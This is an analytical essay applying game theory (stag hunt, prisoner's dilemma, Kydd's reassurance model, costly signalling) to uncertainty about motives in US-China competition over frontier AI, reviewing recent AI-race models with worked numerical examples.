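# Uncertainty about rivals' intentions and costly reassurance in AI competition

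## The problem of reading a rival's motives in AI

Governments increasingly treat advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of military and economic power, and the two countries that lead its development, the United States and China, are strategic rivals. Each has a reason to hurry, because falling behind might leave it at the other's mercy, and a reason to go slowly, because many researchers warn that haste could produce systems that nobody can control. How each government weighs these risks depends partly on what it thinks the other wants. Scholars of international relations have long studied uncertainty about a rival's intentions, mostly in connection with weapons, and their concepts apply to AI with some complications.

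Two states that would each slow down if they were sure the other would too may still race if they are unsure. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) illustrates one side of this problem with numbers. In its example, the United States is close to building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task. It sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of the system, which it regards as ruin. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, and it regards that as ruin too, since China would either lose control of the system or gain the power to dictate terms. The United States therefore builds, even if it has no wish to dominate anyone, because building carries a 10 per cent chance of ruin and holding back carries 20 per cent. If it put the chance of China building superintelligence below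 10 per cent, the same reasoning would lead it to stop.

China may be making the same calculation about the United States. A promise from Beijing to hold back would not prove its intentions, because a government that planned to race would make the same promise. Even if Washington were sure that Beijing meant no harm, it would still have to consider whether Beijing trusted American intentions.

### Two types of state and two games

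In game theory, a player's "type" is a characteristic that other players cannot observe, which here means a state's motives. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, distinguish benign types from hostile ones, also called security seekers and expansionists. A security seeker prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a rival that cooperates, while an expansionist prefers to exploit it. Trust here means the probability that one state assigns to the other being a security seeker.

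These definitions distinguish states by what they would do if they knew their rival would cooperate. A security seeker may still arm, race and refuse every compromise as long as it distrusts the other side, so hostile-looking conduct is poor evidence of hostile aims.

Two standard games show the difference. In each, two states choose between restraint and racing without knowing the other's choice. Yoder and Haynes use four payoffs, from 2 for the best outcome to −1 for the worst. Each cell lists State A's payoff first, then State B's.

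Stag hunt (both states are security seekers):

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| A races | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Prisoner's dilemma (both states are expansionists):

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| A races | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

In the stag hunt, State A does best by matching State B's choice. If B restrains, A gets 2 by restraining and 1 by racing. If B races, A gets −1 by restraining and 0 by racing. Joint restraint and joint racing are both stable, meaning neither state gains by changing its choice alone, but both states prefer joint restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 0, though each would get 1 if both restrained.

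The two tables are identical except that the 2 and the 1 are swapped. Both types lose equally from restraining alone and get the same payoff from a mutual race. So once a race is under way, a security seeker and an expansionist have the same reason to continue it.

An expansionist state races whatever its rival does, so a security seeker facing one does best to race as well. A security seeker therefore has to judge which kind of rival it faces, and restraint makes sense only if it trusts the rival enough. Otherwise it takes precautions, which make the rival less secure. The rival responds in kind, and two states with no real quarrel end up competing. Political scientists call this the security dilemma.

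Statements alone do little to resolve uncertainty about a rival's motives. Many are cheap talk, meaning they carry the same penalty, usually none, whether or not the speaker is sincere. Some would not distinguish a security seeker from an expansionist even if everyone believed them. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* replays clips in which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that America wants to keep its lead in AI and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says that it cannot lose the "AI arms race" to China. Both an expansionist and a security seeker afraid of being overtaken could say these things.

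A costly signal is an act that would set back a state with hostile aims more than one with benign aims, so the hostile state is less likely to take it. Yoder and Haynes give the examples of cutting military investment, passing up easy chances to expand and investing in mainly defensive technology. An expansionist that does these things gives up conquests it wanted, while a security seeker gives up much less. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, uses a broader definition, in which a signal is costly if going back on it would damage the sender politically, reputationally or financially. This definition covers threats as well as reassurance, which aims to convince a rival that one's goals are compatible with its security. However, a penalty for backing down does not by itself reveal a state's aims, because the signal is uninformative if an expansionist would willingly accept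 the penalty.

### Why AI obscures motives

Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, matters most in this rivalry. Developers produce such a model through a training run, a long computation on thousands of specialised chips.

Frontier AI has few visible features that reveal a military purpose, unlike a warship, which an observer can tell from a freighter by its guns and armour. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that a single cluster of chips may serve scientific research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A security seeker that wants better medicines and a sound defence will build much the same data centres as an expansionist that wants to coerce its neighbours. The overlap also weakens gestures of restraint, because a rival knows that a state could quickly restart a closed military AI project if its companies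 go on training general-purpose models.

Outsiders also struggle to see how far a competitor has got. Daley argues that a large training run is fairly visible because it needs chips, electricity and coordination. But developers can also add capabilities without a new run, for instance by letting an existing model use more computing power to reason through each answer. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that existing tests of what models can do are imprecise and often measure the wrong things. They expect rival governments to reach different conclusions about who is ahead. This uncertainty makes motives harder to read too, because modest public activity looks like restraint if the state is behind but like concealment if it is secretly ahead.

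Private firms make much of the progress in AI, and CSET observes that their interests may diverge from those of their home state. When a company speeds up, a foreign government has to guess whether the state ordered it, welcomed it or failed to prevent it. That government may guess wrong. Patell and Guest (2026) warn in *Demonstrating Restraint* that America's adversaries might believe Washington has close ties to its AI companies even where the ties are loose.

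A lead in AI may also compound. AI systems can help with AI research, so a state with slightly better systems might improve them faster, and a small gap might become a large one. Rendall and colleagues think the beginnings of this loop are arguably already visible in the work AI coding agents do for developers. In the extreme case, a state could gain what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose its preferred outcomes on all others and keep doing so.

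Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is attainable. The leading state would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a level it could bear, which requires a series of demanding technical conditions to hold at once. Rendall and colleagues report other reasons for doubt, including the political scientist James Fearon's argument that rivals could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and the view that espionage would soon erode any lead. Katzke and Futerman add that competitors can keep pace if capabilities grow gradually.

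When reading a rival's motives, though, it matters less whether a decisive advantage is feasible than whether governments believe it is. A government that believes this will see the −1 in the tables as far too mild a penalty for restraining alone, which could lead to permanent subordination rather than the temporary setback threatened by an ordinary arms race. It will also want the lead for itself, if only to deny it to others. The prospect of a compounding lead thus pushes security seekers to behave as an expansionist would.

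### Doubt about aims and doubt about concern for catastrophe

Analysts disagree about which of the two games describes competition over AI. Katzke and Futerman argue for the stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They argue that each state would rather hold back if the other did, because a race raises the risks of great-power war, of losing control of AI and of concentrating power at home. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which mutual cooperation yields the most economic growth but mutual sabotage prevails.

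*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also arrives at a prisoner's dilemma. It defines a state's security as the state's own AI capability minus the product of its rival's capability and a positive "rivalry coefficient". A state that pauses for safety while its rival continues therefore becomes less secure by definition. The formula omits the danger of losing control of AI, on the reasoning that defeat by a rival is the more immediate threat. The result thus depends on an assumption about what states want and fear, and a rival cannot observe either.

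A report from the US research organisation RAND shows where one game turns into the other. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Abraham, Kavner and Moon imagine two equal countries developing artificial general intelligence, AI that can stand in for human thought in most economic and military tasks. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that neglects precautions. The country that gets there first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is less than one half. Acceleration by either country imposes a cost *c* on both, representing the risk of catastrophe. When its rival keeps to the baseline pace, a country that accelerates gains

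(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

and pays *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, their preferences have the order of the stag hunt, and joint restraint is stable. In either case a country that expects its rival to accelerate will do the same, because it then bears *c* whatever it chooses.

Let *x* be 0.25 and *A* − *B* be 8, so that accelerating alone gains 2. A country that puts the harm from a catastrophe at 3 will hold back if its rival does. A country with the same gain that puts the harm at only 1 will race. A country that puts the harm at 3 but values winning twice as much will also race, because its gain rises to 4. Other countries would see the same behavior in both cases and could not tell whether it came from little concern about the danger or a strong desire to win. A wide gap between *A* and *B* can also come from fear of coming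 second rather than ambition, so a government with defensive motives may behave like an expansionist one.

A rival may be unsure both what a state would do with superior power and how seriously it takes the danger of catastrophe.

Doubt about catastrophe can by itself decide whether a state races or pauses. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with calculations that express the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence as a multiple of the value of winning safely, and assume that racing brings a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, the paper's formulas imply that a state races whatever its rival does if it puts the harm below about 1.6 times the value of winning safely. If it puts the harm above about 8.9 times that value, it pauses whatever its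 rival does, because in this model a cautious state that still wins averts the disaster. Between those thresholds, a state pauses only if it expects its rival to pause. The three cases differ only in the state's estimate of the harm, since the value of winning is held constant. The exact thresholds depend on the assumed inputs and mean little in themselves.

Neither model covers a state that is unsure how its rival sees the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries perceive the risks and benefits alike, while Roussel and colleagues treat the cost as an objective quantity and leave differences of belief to later work. Yet such differences are likely. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), some will treat AI as an ordinary technological race, run for economic and strategic reasons, while many prominent experts believe it could lead to human extinction.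 The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warns in the same paper that this lack of shared understanding could undermine both agreements and deterrence.

The conduct of the United States and China leaves room for both doubts. Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration has declared global dominance in AI its goal and has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would pursue the ends its makers intend. They see no clear public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank cited by Roussel and colleagues, reads the Chinese evidence differently. It points to a roadmap towards superintelligence from the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, with more than $53 billion of investment. Part of the difficulty is judging whether a company's roadmap is evidence of its government's aims.

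Roussel and colleagues think that governments' estimates of the danger are rising, citing expert warnings, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and the founding of national AI safety institutes. These are decent evidence that officials have heard the warnings, but much weaker evidence of how much any government would slow down in response.

Evidence about whether a state is expansionist may not reveal whether it takes the risks of AI seriously, and vice versa. Strict safety testing can show that a state fears losing control of its AI, but an expansionist state also has good reason to test strictly, since it cannot dominate others with a system that does not obey it. A state that convinces its rival it has no expansionist aims may still believe the danger is imaginary and train a system that escapes its control and harms both countries.

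## How doubt about motives breaks a stag hunt

A security seeker that knew its rival was also a security seeker could safely restrain itself. If the rival may be an expansionist, the security seeker can't be sure that either the stag hunt or the prisoner's dilemma describes their situation. The political scientist Andrew Kydd modelled the security dilemma as doubt about which game the two states are in. Yoder and Haynes set out the mixed case using the same payoffs as before.

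Mixed game (State A is a security seeker, State B an expansionist):

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 2, 1 | −1, 2 |
| A races | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Here both states race and get a payoff of 0. But A cannot see B's type, so it has to choose without knowing whether it is in this game or the stag hunt.

### How much trust restraint requires

Let *t* be A's trust, the probability that B is a security seeker, and suppose for now that a security-seeking B would restrain. If A restrains, it gets 2 with probability *t* and −1 otherwise, an average of 3*t* − 1. If A races, it gets 1 with probability *t* and 0 otherwise, an average of *t*. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 3*t* − 1 ≥ *t*, or *t* ≥ 1/2.

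The threshold rises quickly with the damage from restraining alone. If that payoff drops from −1 to −4, A needs trust of 0.8. For a loss of *L*, the threshold is

*L* / (1 + *L*)

which gives 0.9 for a loss of 9 and 0.99 for a loss of 99. With a loss of 4, a government that thinks its rival three times as likely to be a security seeker as an expansionist has trust of 0.75, and it will still race.

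Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) explains why this loss is larger in some rivalries than in others. A state that restrains alone can still protect itself if defence is easier than attack, and a state that seeks only security can arm without alarming its neighbours if defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. Neither condition gives states much reassurance about AI, because peaceful and military data centres look much alike and a government that fears a decisive strategic advantage will put *L* very high. A leading state might lower *L* by promising not to exploit its lead, but only if its rivals believed the promise.

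### When each side fears the other's fear

A may race even if it trusts B's motives, because a security seeker may race out of fear. Suppose A puts the probability that B is a security seeker at 0.6, but thinks that only 80 per cent of security seekers would show restraint in B's position. The chance that B shows restraint is then 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so A races because this is below the threshold of one half.

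The nervous 20 per cent of security seekers race because they distrust the other side. The remaining 80 per cent had been willing to restrain, but they can also calculate that the chance of the other side restraining is only 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, which is too low for them as well. Once each side expects the other to reason this way, no security seeker restrains, although all of them have trust of 0.6 or could have had it. That level of trust would have been enough if each had expected every security seeker to restrain. Unequal trust has the same effect. If A's trust in B is 0.9 but B's trust in A is only 0.4, B will race, and so will A if it knows this.

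Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) distinguish these problems in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*. Mistrust is doubt about an adversary's preferences or capabilities, and misunderstanding is doubt about what the adversary believes. Their third category, misperception, is a mistaken view of what the adversary has done. A government with good intelligence about its rival's aims might overcome its mistrust but still face misunderstanding, because the rival may not know what the government has learned.

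Public talk of a race can add to this second kind of doubt. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing towards superintelligence now, it may feel compelled to if the American story of a race takes hold. Chinese officials who hear that Washington believes China is racing have reason to expect Washington to race. They would then have a motive to race too, even if they had always regarded the United States as a security seeker.

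In the model in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004), two players decide simultaneously whether to acquire new weapons. Each almost certainly prefers most that neither does, but would arm if it expected the other to. Each also has a small chance of being a type that always arms. Through a multiplier effect, even an arbitrarily small chance of such a type can make an arms race certain.

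An invented example shows how the multiplier works. Suppose 5 per cent of states are expansionists, which always race. The other 95 per cent are security seekers, which show restraint only if they are sure enough that a rival will too. The certainty they require is spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. The chance that a rival shows restraint is at most 95 per cent, so security seekers that require more than that race, which cuts the chance to about 90 per cent. Those that require more than 90 per cent then race too, which cuts it to about 86 per cent. Each step multiplies the chance by 0.95, so it falls below one half after 14 steps and keeps falling towards zero.

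The chain requires some states at every level of caution. If every security seeker needed exactly 50 per cent confidence that its rival would cooperate, a 5 per cent share of expansionists would not stop any of them from cooperating. Small doubts are therefore most dangerous where governments differ widely in how cautious they are and cannot tell how cautious their rival is.

### What talking can and cannot repair

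With the payoffs above, even a security seeker has a reason to lie if the two sides try to reassure each other by promising restraint. If it has decided to race out of fear, it gets 1 when the rival restrains and 0 when the rival races. It also prefers that the rival restrain if it plans to restrain itself, so it will promise restraint whatever it plans to do, just as an expansionist would.

Cheap talk can still help. Baliga and Sjöström find that if players who always arm are rare enough, letting the players talk first creates an equilibrium in which the chance of an arms race is close to zero. Talk can do this without identifying every expansionist. In the example above, most security seekers would accept a 5 per cent risk of meeting an expansionist. They race because the expansionists set off a chain of fear, which messages can stop from spreading. This is only one possible outcome, since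 two states can always ignore what they hear and race as before.

Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, are more pessimistic. They find that in some situations even minor misperceptions prevent cooperation, and that talking beforehand often fails to restore it. Their model involves higher-order uncertainty, or doubt about what the other side believes, including its beliefs about one's own beliefs.

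Suppose restraint in AI development is safe only if neither country is more than six months ahead, and each government's estimate of the gap may be wrong by up to a month. A government that estimates four and a half months knows that restraint is safe, because the true gap is at most five and a half. But its rival may have estimated six and a half months and decided to race. A government that estimates three months has to allow for a rival that estimated four and a half and therefore worries that the other side will race. A government can thus have doubts about its rival even when its own evidence is reassuring, and a friendly message does not remove those doubts if a frightened government would send the same one.

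These two results suggest that talk works best when both sides already think expansionists are rare and mainly need to settle what to expect of each other. It helps much less when rivals seriously suspect each other's motives. Yoder and Haynes point out that Acharya and Ramsay allow only costless talk, so their result does not rule out reassurance through costly acts, such as cooperating on a smaller matter before a larger one.

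### A danger that both sides share

The calculations so far would fit any arms race, but with AI, a state that races may also bring disaster on itself. The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues includes a shared loss from catastrophe, which can be added to the stag hunt by subtracting an expected loss, *c*, from both payoffs whenever either state races. Here *c* is the probability of catastrophe multiplied by its harm. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates.

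Stag hunt with a shared danger (both states are security seekers):

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 2, 2 | −1 − *c*, 1 − *c* |
| A races | 1 − *c*, −1 − *c* | −*c*, −*c* |

If A races, it now expects *t* − *c*. If A restrains, it expects 2*t* − (1 − *t*)(1 + *c*). Restraint is at least as good when

*t* ≥ 1 / (2 + *c*)

The threshold is one half when *c* is zero, one third when *c* is 1, and 0.1 when *c* is 8. The danger lowers the threshold because A can prevent a catastrophe only if B restrains; if B races, A bears *c* whatever it does. In the earlier example, the chance that B restrained was 0.48. Even a small shared danger would have saved cooperation there, because the threshold falls below 0.48 once *c* reaches 0.1.

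The danger also changes an expansionist's preferences. Exploiting a rival that restrains now brings it 2 − *c*, while joint restraint brings 1. Once *c* exceeds 1, it prefers joint restraint, and it will restrain if it thinks the chance that its rival will restrain is at least 1/*c*. When *c* is 4, that chance must be at least 25 per cent for an expansionist and about 17 per cent for a security seeker. The expansionist would still like to dominate, but racing has become too dangerous a way to do it. Its restraint is therefore poor evidence of benign aims, and its rival most needs to know whether it believes in the danger.

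A larger loss from restraining alone pushes the other way. With a loss of *L* the threshold becomes *L* / (1 + *L* + *c*), which gives these values:

| Loss from restraining alone | *c* = 0 | *c* = 1 | *c* = 3 | *c* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Katzke and Futerman give a reason to expect *L* and *c* to be large together. A system that gave one country a decisive military advantage would have to outclass every rival's AI as well as every army. That suggests very rapid progress, which leaves little time to develop ways of controlling the system. A government that accepts the first half of this argument but not the second will judge *L* to be large and *c* to be small, and it will demand almost complete trust before it restrains itself.

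The arithmetic assumes that one racer is no less dangerous than two. If a second racer added to the danger, a state that held back alone would at least prevent that increase, so it could hold back with less trust in its rival.

### What the AI race models assume

Recent models of AI races show when joint restraint could be stable, but the main ones leave out doubt about motives. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, comes closest to the calculation above. Its example gives each state 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a joint race and 0 for restraining alone. (The printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but the text makes the order clear.) With these numbers, a state should restrain if it thinks there is at least a one in nine chance that its rival will.

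Katzke and Futerman conclude that checks on an agreement could support cooperation even if they were far from perfect. This conclusion assumes that restraining alone is only slightly worse than a joint race. If the payoff from restraining alone were −7 instead of 0, the threshold would rise back to one half. They could defend the assumption by arguing that a joint race is close to the worst outcome, given the dangers they see in it, so a state that restrains alone has little more to lose.

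They also suggest that two governments could establish trust by showing each other that they are rational. That would be enough if every rational government preferred joint restraint, but an expansionist government that thinks the danger is small would rationally race. The paper does not consider this possibility because it has no hidden types.

In a paper on a moratorium on superintelligence, Roussel and colleagues add differences in capability and describe four "worlds". In Safe Harmony both states pause, and in Preemption both race. In Trust each state pauses only if it expects the other to. In Subversion the leading state pauses while the trailing state races.

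Their formulas show how Subversion comes about. In one example, a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, the leader would have a 90 per cent chance of winning if both states made the same choice. The leader pauses whatever its rival does once it puts the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence at about the value of winning safely. The laggard races whatever the leader does until it puts the harm at about 3.7 times that value. Between those two levels, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The two states have the same preferences in the model, so the laggard races only because it is behind, even though its behaviour looks like expansionism.

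This model includes hostility only as part of the "winner's advantage", a number both sides know. For two equal states, lowering that number from 1 to 0.7 reduces the harm needed for a state to match a rival's pause from about 1.6 times the value of winning safely to about 0.8 times. A real government would have to guess how much its rival values victory. The paper says that diplomatic trust and signals of intention decide the outcome in the Trust world, but its formulas include neither, and the uncertainty in them is about the technology.

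Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two profit-seeking firms and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm continually chooses how fast to develop, from a full pause to maximum speed. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction, *g*, of that maximum speed. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

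If the risk is low, only racing is stable. If it is high, only "pacing" is, in which firms that are level wait for safety to catch up. In the middle range both are stable, as in a stag hunt. The model allows a simple test of when two level firms would earn more by keeping step with safety than by racing for ever. They do so if the effective rate of disaster from racing exceeds

(1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

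where *α* is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit and *β* is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If *α* is 0.5 a year, *β* is 0.3 and safety advances at half the maximum speed, the figure is 0.1, or slightly under a 10 per cent chance of disaster a year.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but even safety progress close to the maximum speed does not eliminate the racing equilibrium. Pacing is harder to sustain if a firm's internal systems become visible only after a delay, because cheating becomes more attractive when the firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The model thus includes uncertainty about what a rival has done, but it assumes that each firm knows exactly what the other wants. It therefore cannot show how suspicion of a rival's aims would affect the middle range, where the firms' expectations of each other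 matter most.

Abraham and colleagues likewise leave private information to future work. The models of AI competition that include a shared catastrophe therefore don't include hidden motives. Kydd's general theory of mistrust does, but it has no shared catastrophe.

### Whether the AI race is a stag hunt at all

Some writers think the stag hunt is the wrong model for AI competition. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes two of them and argues against their view. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a treaty would be extremely unstable because breaking out would be too easy and the prize too great. Hunter Ash argues that AI differs from nuclear weapons because building it and using it are the same act. Ash thinks a country that holds back cannot retaliate after a rival succeeds, so restraint makes sense only if the chance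 of catastrophe is well above 50 per cent.

The essay uses a small model in which both sides get 0 if nobody builds superintelligence. A side that builds it alone either wins or, with probability *q*, loses control and brings ruin on both. If ruin is nine times as bad as winning is good, building alone has a negative expected payoff once *q* exceeds 10 per cent. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it. If ruin is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent, and Ash's figure of 50 per cent is right only if ruin is as bad as winning is good. The harm from losing to a rival does not affect the threshold, which depends only on the choice facing a state whose rival holds back.

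The race therefore need not be a prisoner's dilemma, but a stag hunt can still require a great deal of trust. In the essay's model, with losing as bad as winning is good and ruin nine times as bad, a state should restrain if it puts the chance that its rival restrains at (1 − *q*)/9*q* or more. That threshold is about 90 per cent when *q* is 11 per cent, just past the crossover. It falls to 44 per cent when *q* is 20 per cent and 26 per cent when *q* is 30 per cent. If losing is instead five times as bad as winning is good, the threshold at a *q* of 20 per cent rises from 44 to 71 per cent. Ash's point about retaliation therefore still matters, because making losing worse increases the trust that restraint requires, even though it does not turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

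The objection is stronger if governments regard defeat as comparable to extinction. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. They compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". If such officials see ruin as hardly worse than losing, and prize victory as highly as they fear defeat, the crossover moves towards 50 per cent. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also describes a worse case, in which both sides would rather race together than pause together. This happens if the risk of ruin is very small and the benefit of winning is greater than the harm of losing. Reassurance would then be pointless, because neither side would want to pause.

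Countries can sometimes sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma, because they choose their pace repeatedly. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, with a probability *p* that general AI does not arrive in a given round. Suppose accelerating alone offers an expected gain of 2 when the breakthrough comes and adds a loss of 1 from catastrophe, so that a single round is a prisoner's dilemma. If *p* is 0.9, joint restraint is still stable as long as careful development earns each country at least 0.11 more per round before the breakthrough than accelerating alone would. If *p* is 0.5, it has to earn at least 1 more. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain as the breakthrough approaches. Root extends a model of the race to include risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment, which could create conditions for cooperation.

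Which game the governments are playing therefore depends partly on what each believes, and their beliefs may differ. In the essay's model, a government that puts the risk of ruin at 5 per cent will race whatever its rival does. A government that puts the risk at 30 per cent would hold back if it saw at least a 26 per cent chance that its rival would too, but it will race if it thinks its rival is probably a government that puts the risk at 5 per cent.

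## When a costly act separates security seekers from expansionists

When talks don't settle governments' doubts about each other, they can test each other's intentions through actions, starting with a less important issue. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) modelled two states that can take steps to build trust, and discussed the result in light of Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. Kydd developed the model further in a 2005 book.

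The central result is that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if trustworthy states will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones. We can expect them to, because cooperating carries the same risk for both types, but an expansionist also gives up the chance to exploit its rival.

### A small round before a large one

In the model, two states each know their own type and start with the same level of trust, *t*. They first choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect on a lesser issue. Each then sees the other's choice, revises its trust, and chooses again on the main issue. Kydd's example is a trade treaty followed by a security treaty.

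Yoder and Haynes turned the model into a laboratory game with these payoffs for the main round, which are the earlier stag hunt and prisoner's dilemma on a different scale:

| | Security seeker | Expansionist |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 0.67 |
| It defects, rival cooperates | 0.67 | 1 |
| Both defect | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| It cooperates, rival defects | 0 | 0 |

The first round has the same payoffs as the main one, multiplied by a factor *a*. If *a* is 0.2, the first round is a fifth as important as the main one. *a* can also exceed 1, which makes the first round more important.

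With only the main round, a security seeker would cooperate if its trust was at least one half, as before. A first round helps if it can raise trust from below one half to at least that level. Whether it can depends on the initial level of trust and how much is at stake in the first round.

If trust is already above one half and little is at stake in the first round, both types cooperate in that round. This is a pooling equilibrium, a stable outcome in which both types act alike, so neither side learns anything about the other's type. Security seekers then cooperate in the main round because they had enough trust to begin with, and expansionist rivals exploit them.

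If trust is below one half and the stakes in the first round are large, both types defect in both rounds. This is also a pooling equilibrium, the outcome that pessimists about international politics expect. Security seekers would like to reveal their type, but cooperating in the first round is too dangerous.

When trust is low and the stakes in the first round are very small, the equilibrium is mixed, and expansionists imitate security seekers only some of the time. If they always did, other states could learn nothing from cooperation, so security seekers would defect in the main round and the imitators would have nobody to exploit. Suppose prior trust is one third and half of all expansionists cooperate at first. Cooperating security seekers and cooperating expansionists then each make up a third of all states, so seeing a rival cooperate raises trust to exactly one half. That is just enough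 for security seekers to be willing to cooperate in the main round. They do so with some probability, and some of those that cooperate get cheated.

When trust is low and the first issue is of moderate size, there is a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which the two types act differently and so reveal their type. Security seekers cooperate in the first round and expansionists defect. Two security seekers can then cooperate fully on the main issue, which neither would have risked without the first round.

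At every level of trust and every value of *a*, there is also an equilibrium in which everyone defects in both rounds because everyone expects it. Kydd sets it aside, arguing that states with enough trust would not settle on mutual defection when they could both do better. That argument is easier to accept for two states with some goodwill than for two governments that have each decided the other's gestures mean nothing.

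### How large the first step has to be

The payoffs show exactly when the types separate. By cooperating in the first round, an expansionist gives up *a*/3 whatever its rival does, because it gets 0.67*a* instead of *a* if the rival cooperates and nothing instead of 0.33*a* if the rival defects. In return it hopes for a victim in the main round. With probability *t* the rival is a security seeker that it could fool, and it would then get 1 instead of 0.33. This hope is worth 2*t*/3, so an expansionist refuses to imitate if

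*a* ≥ 2*t*

A security seeker that cooperates in the first round gains *a*/3 if its rival cooperates and loses *a*/3 if its rival defects. When *t* is below one half, that is a loss on average, of (1 − 2*t*)*a*/3. In the main round it can look forward to joint cooperation with probability *t*, for a payoff of 1 instead of 0.33, which is again worth 2*t*/3. It therefore dares to cooperate if

*a* ≤ 2*t* / (1 − 2*t*)

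Once *t* reaches one half there is no upper limit.

| Prior trust | Smallest stake that deters expansionists | Largest stake security seekers will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.0204 |

A smaller step is enough to prove good intentions where suspicion is greater. An expansionist that thinks its rival is probably an expansionist too has less to gain from a disguise, because it is unlikely to be facing a security seeker it could fool. Even a modest sacrifice then isn't worth making.

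Some signal can separate the two types as long as there is any trust at all, and Kydd concludes that security seekers who find the right signals can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". But at low levels of trust, a signal works only within a narrow range. A first matter worth as much as the main one separates the types whenever trust is between 0.25 and 0.5, while one worth 0.22 of the main one does so only if trust is between about 0.09 and 0.11. If trust is a little higher than the two governments suppose, expansionists will imitate security seekers, and if it is a little lower, security seekers will not send the signal. Two deeply suspicious states would therefore need to know rather exactly how suspicious they are and agree on how much the first matter is worth compared with the main one.

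### Four ways for a signal to be costly

A state that cooperates in Kydd's first round gives up an advantage and exposes itself to loss. States can also make other kinds of sacrifice to show their intentions. Much of the research on these sacrifices concerns threats, which states use to try to prove that they would fight, but the same categories apply to promises.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished tying hands from sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands when they make a public commitment that voters would punish them for breaking. They sink costs when they spend money or effort at the outset, such as by mobilising troops. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the idea of tied hands back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who used game theory to explain how the United States could make its Cold War commitments believable.

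*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) points out that Fearon's two kinds of cost differ both in whether the sender incurs the cost now or later and in whether the cost depends on the sender keeping its word. Combining these two distinctions gives four kinds of cost.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | What happens if it keeps its word | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | It pays nothing | A leader publicly vows to defend an ally and would lose votes by backing down |
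| Sunk | Now | No change | Building a nuclear base on the ally's soil |
| Instalment | Later | No change | Guarding and staffing that base every year |
| Reducible | Now | It recovers some of the cost | Building bomb shelters, which make a war less costly if it comes |

Most real signals combine several kinds of cost. Quek cites $384 million for the special facilities that hold American nuclear weapons at existing foreign airbases, and estimates the upkeep of a single base at about $260 million a year. Over any long period, then, most of the cost comes in instalments. Unlike with sunk costs, the sender may be able to stop paying instalments. If it can, it may also have to tie its hands before a rival will believe that it will make the later payments.

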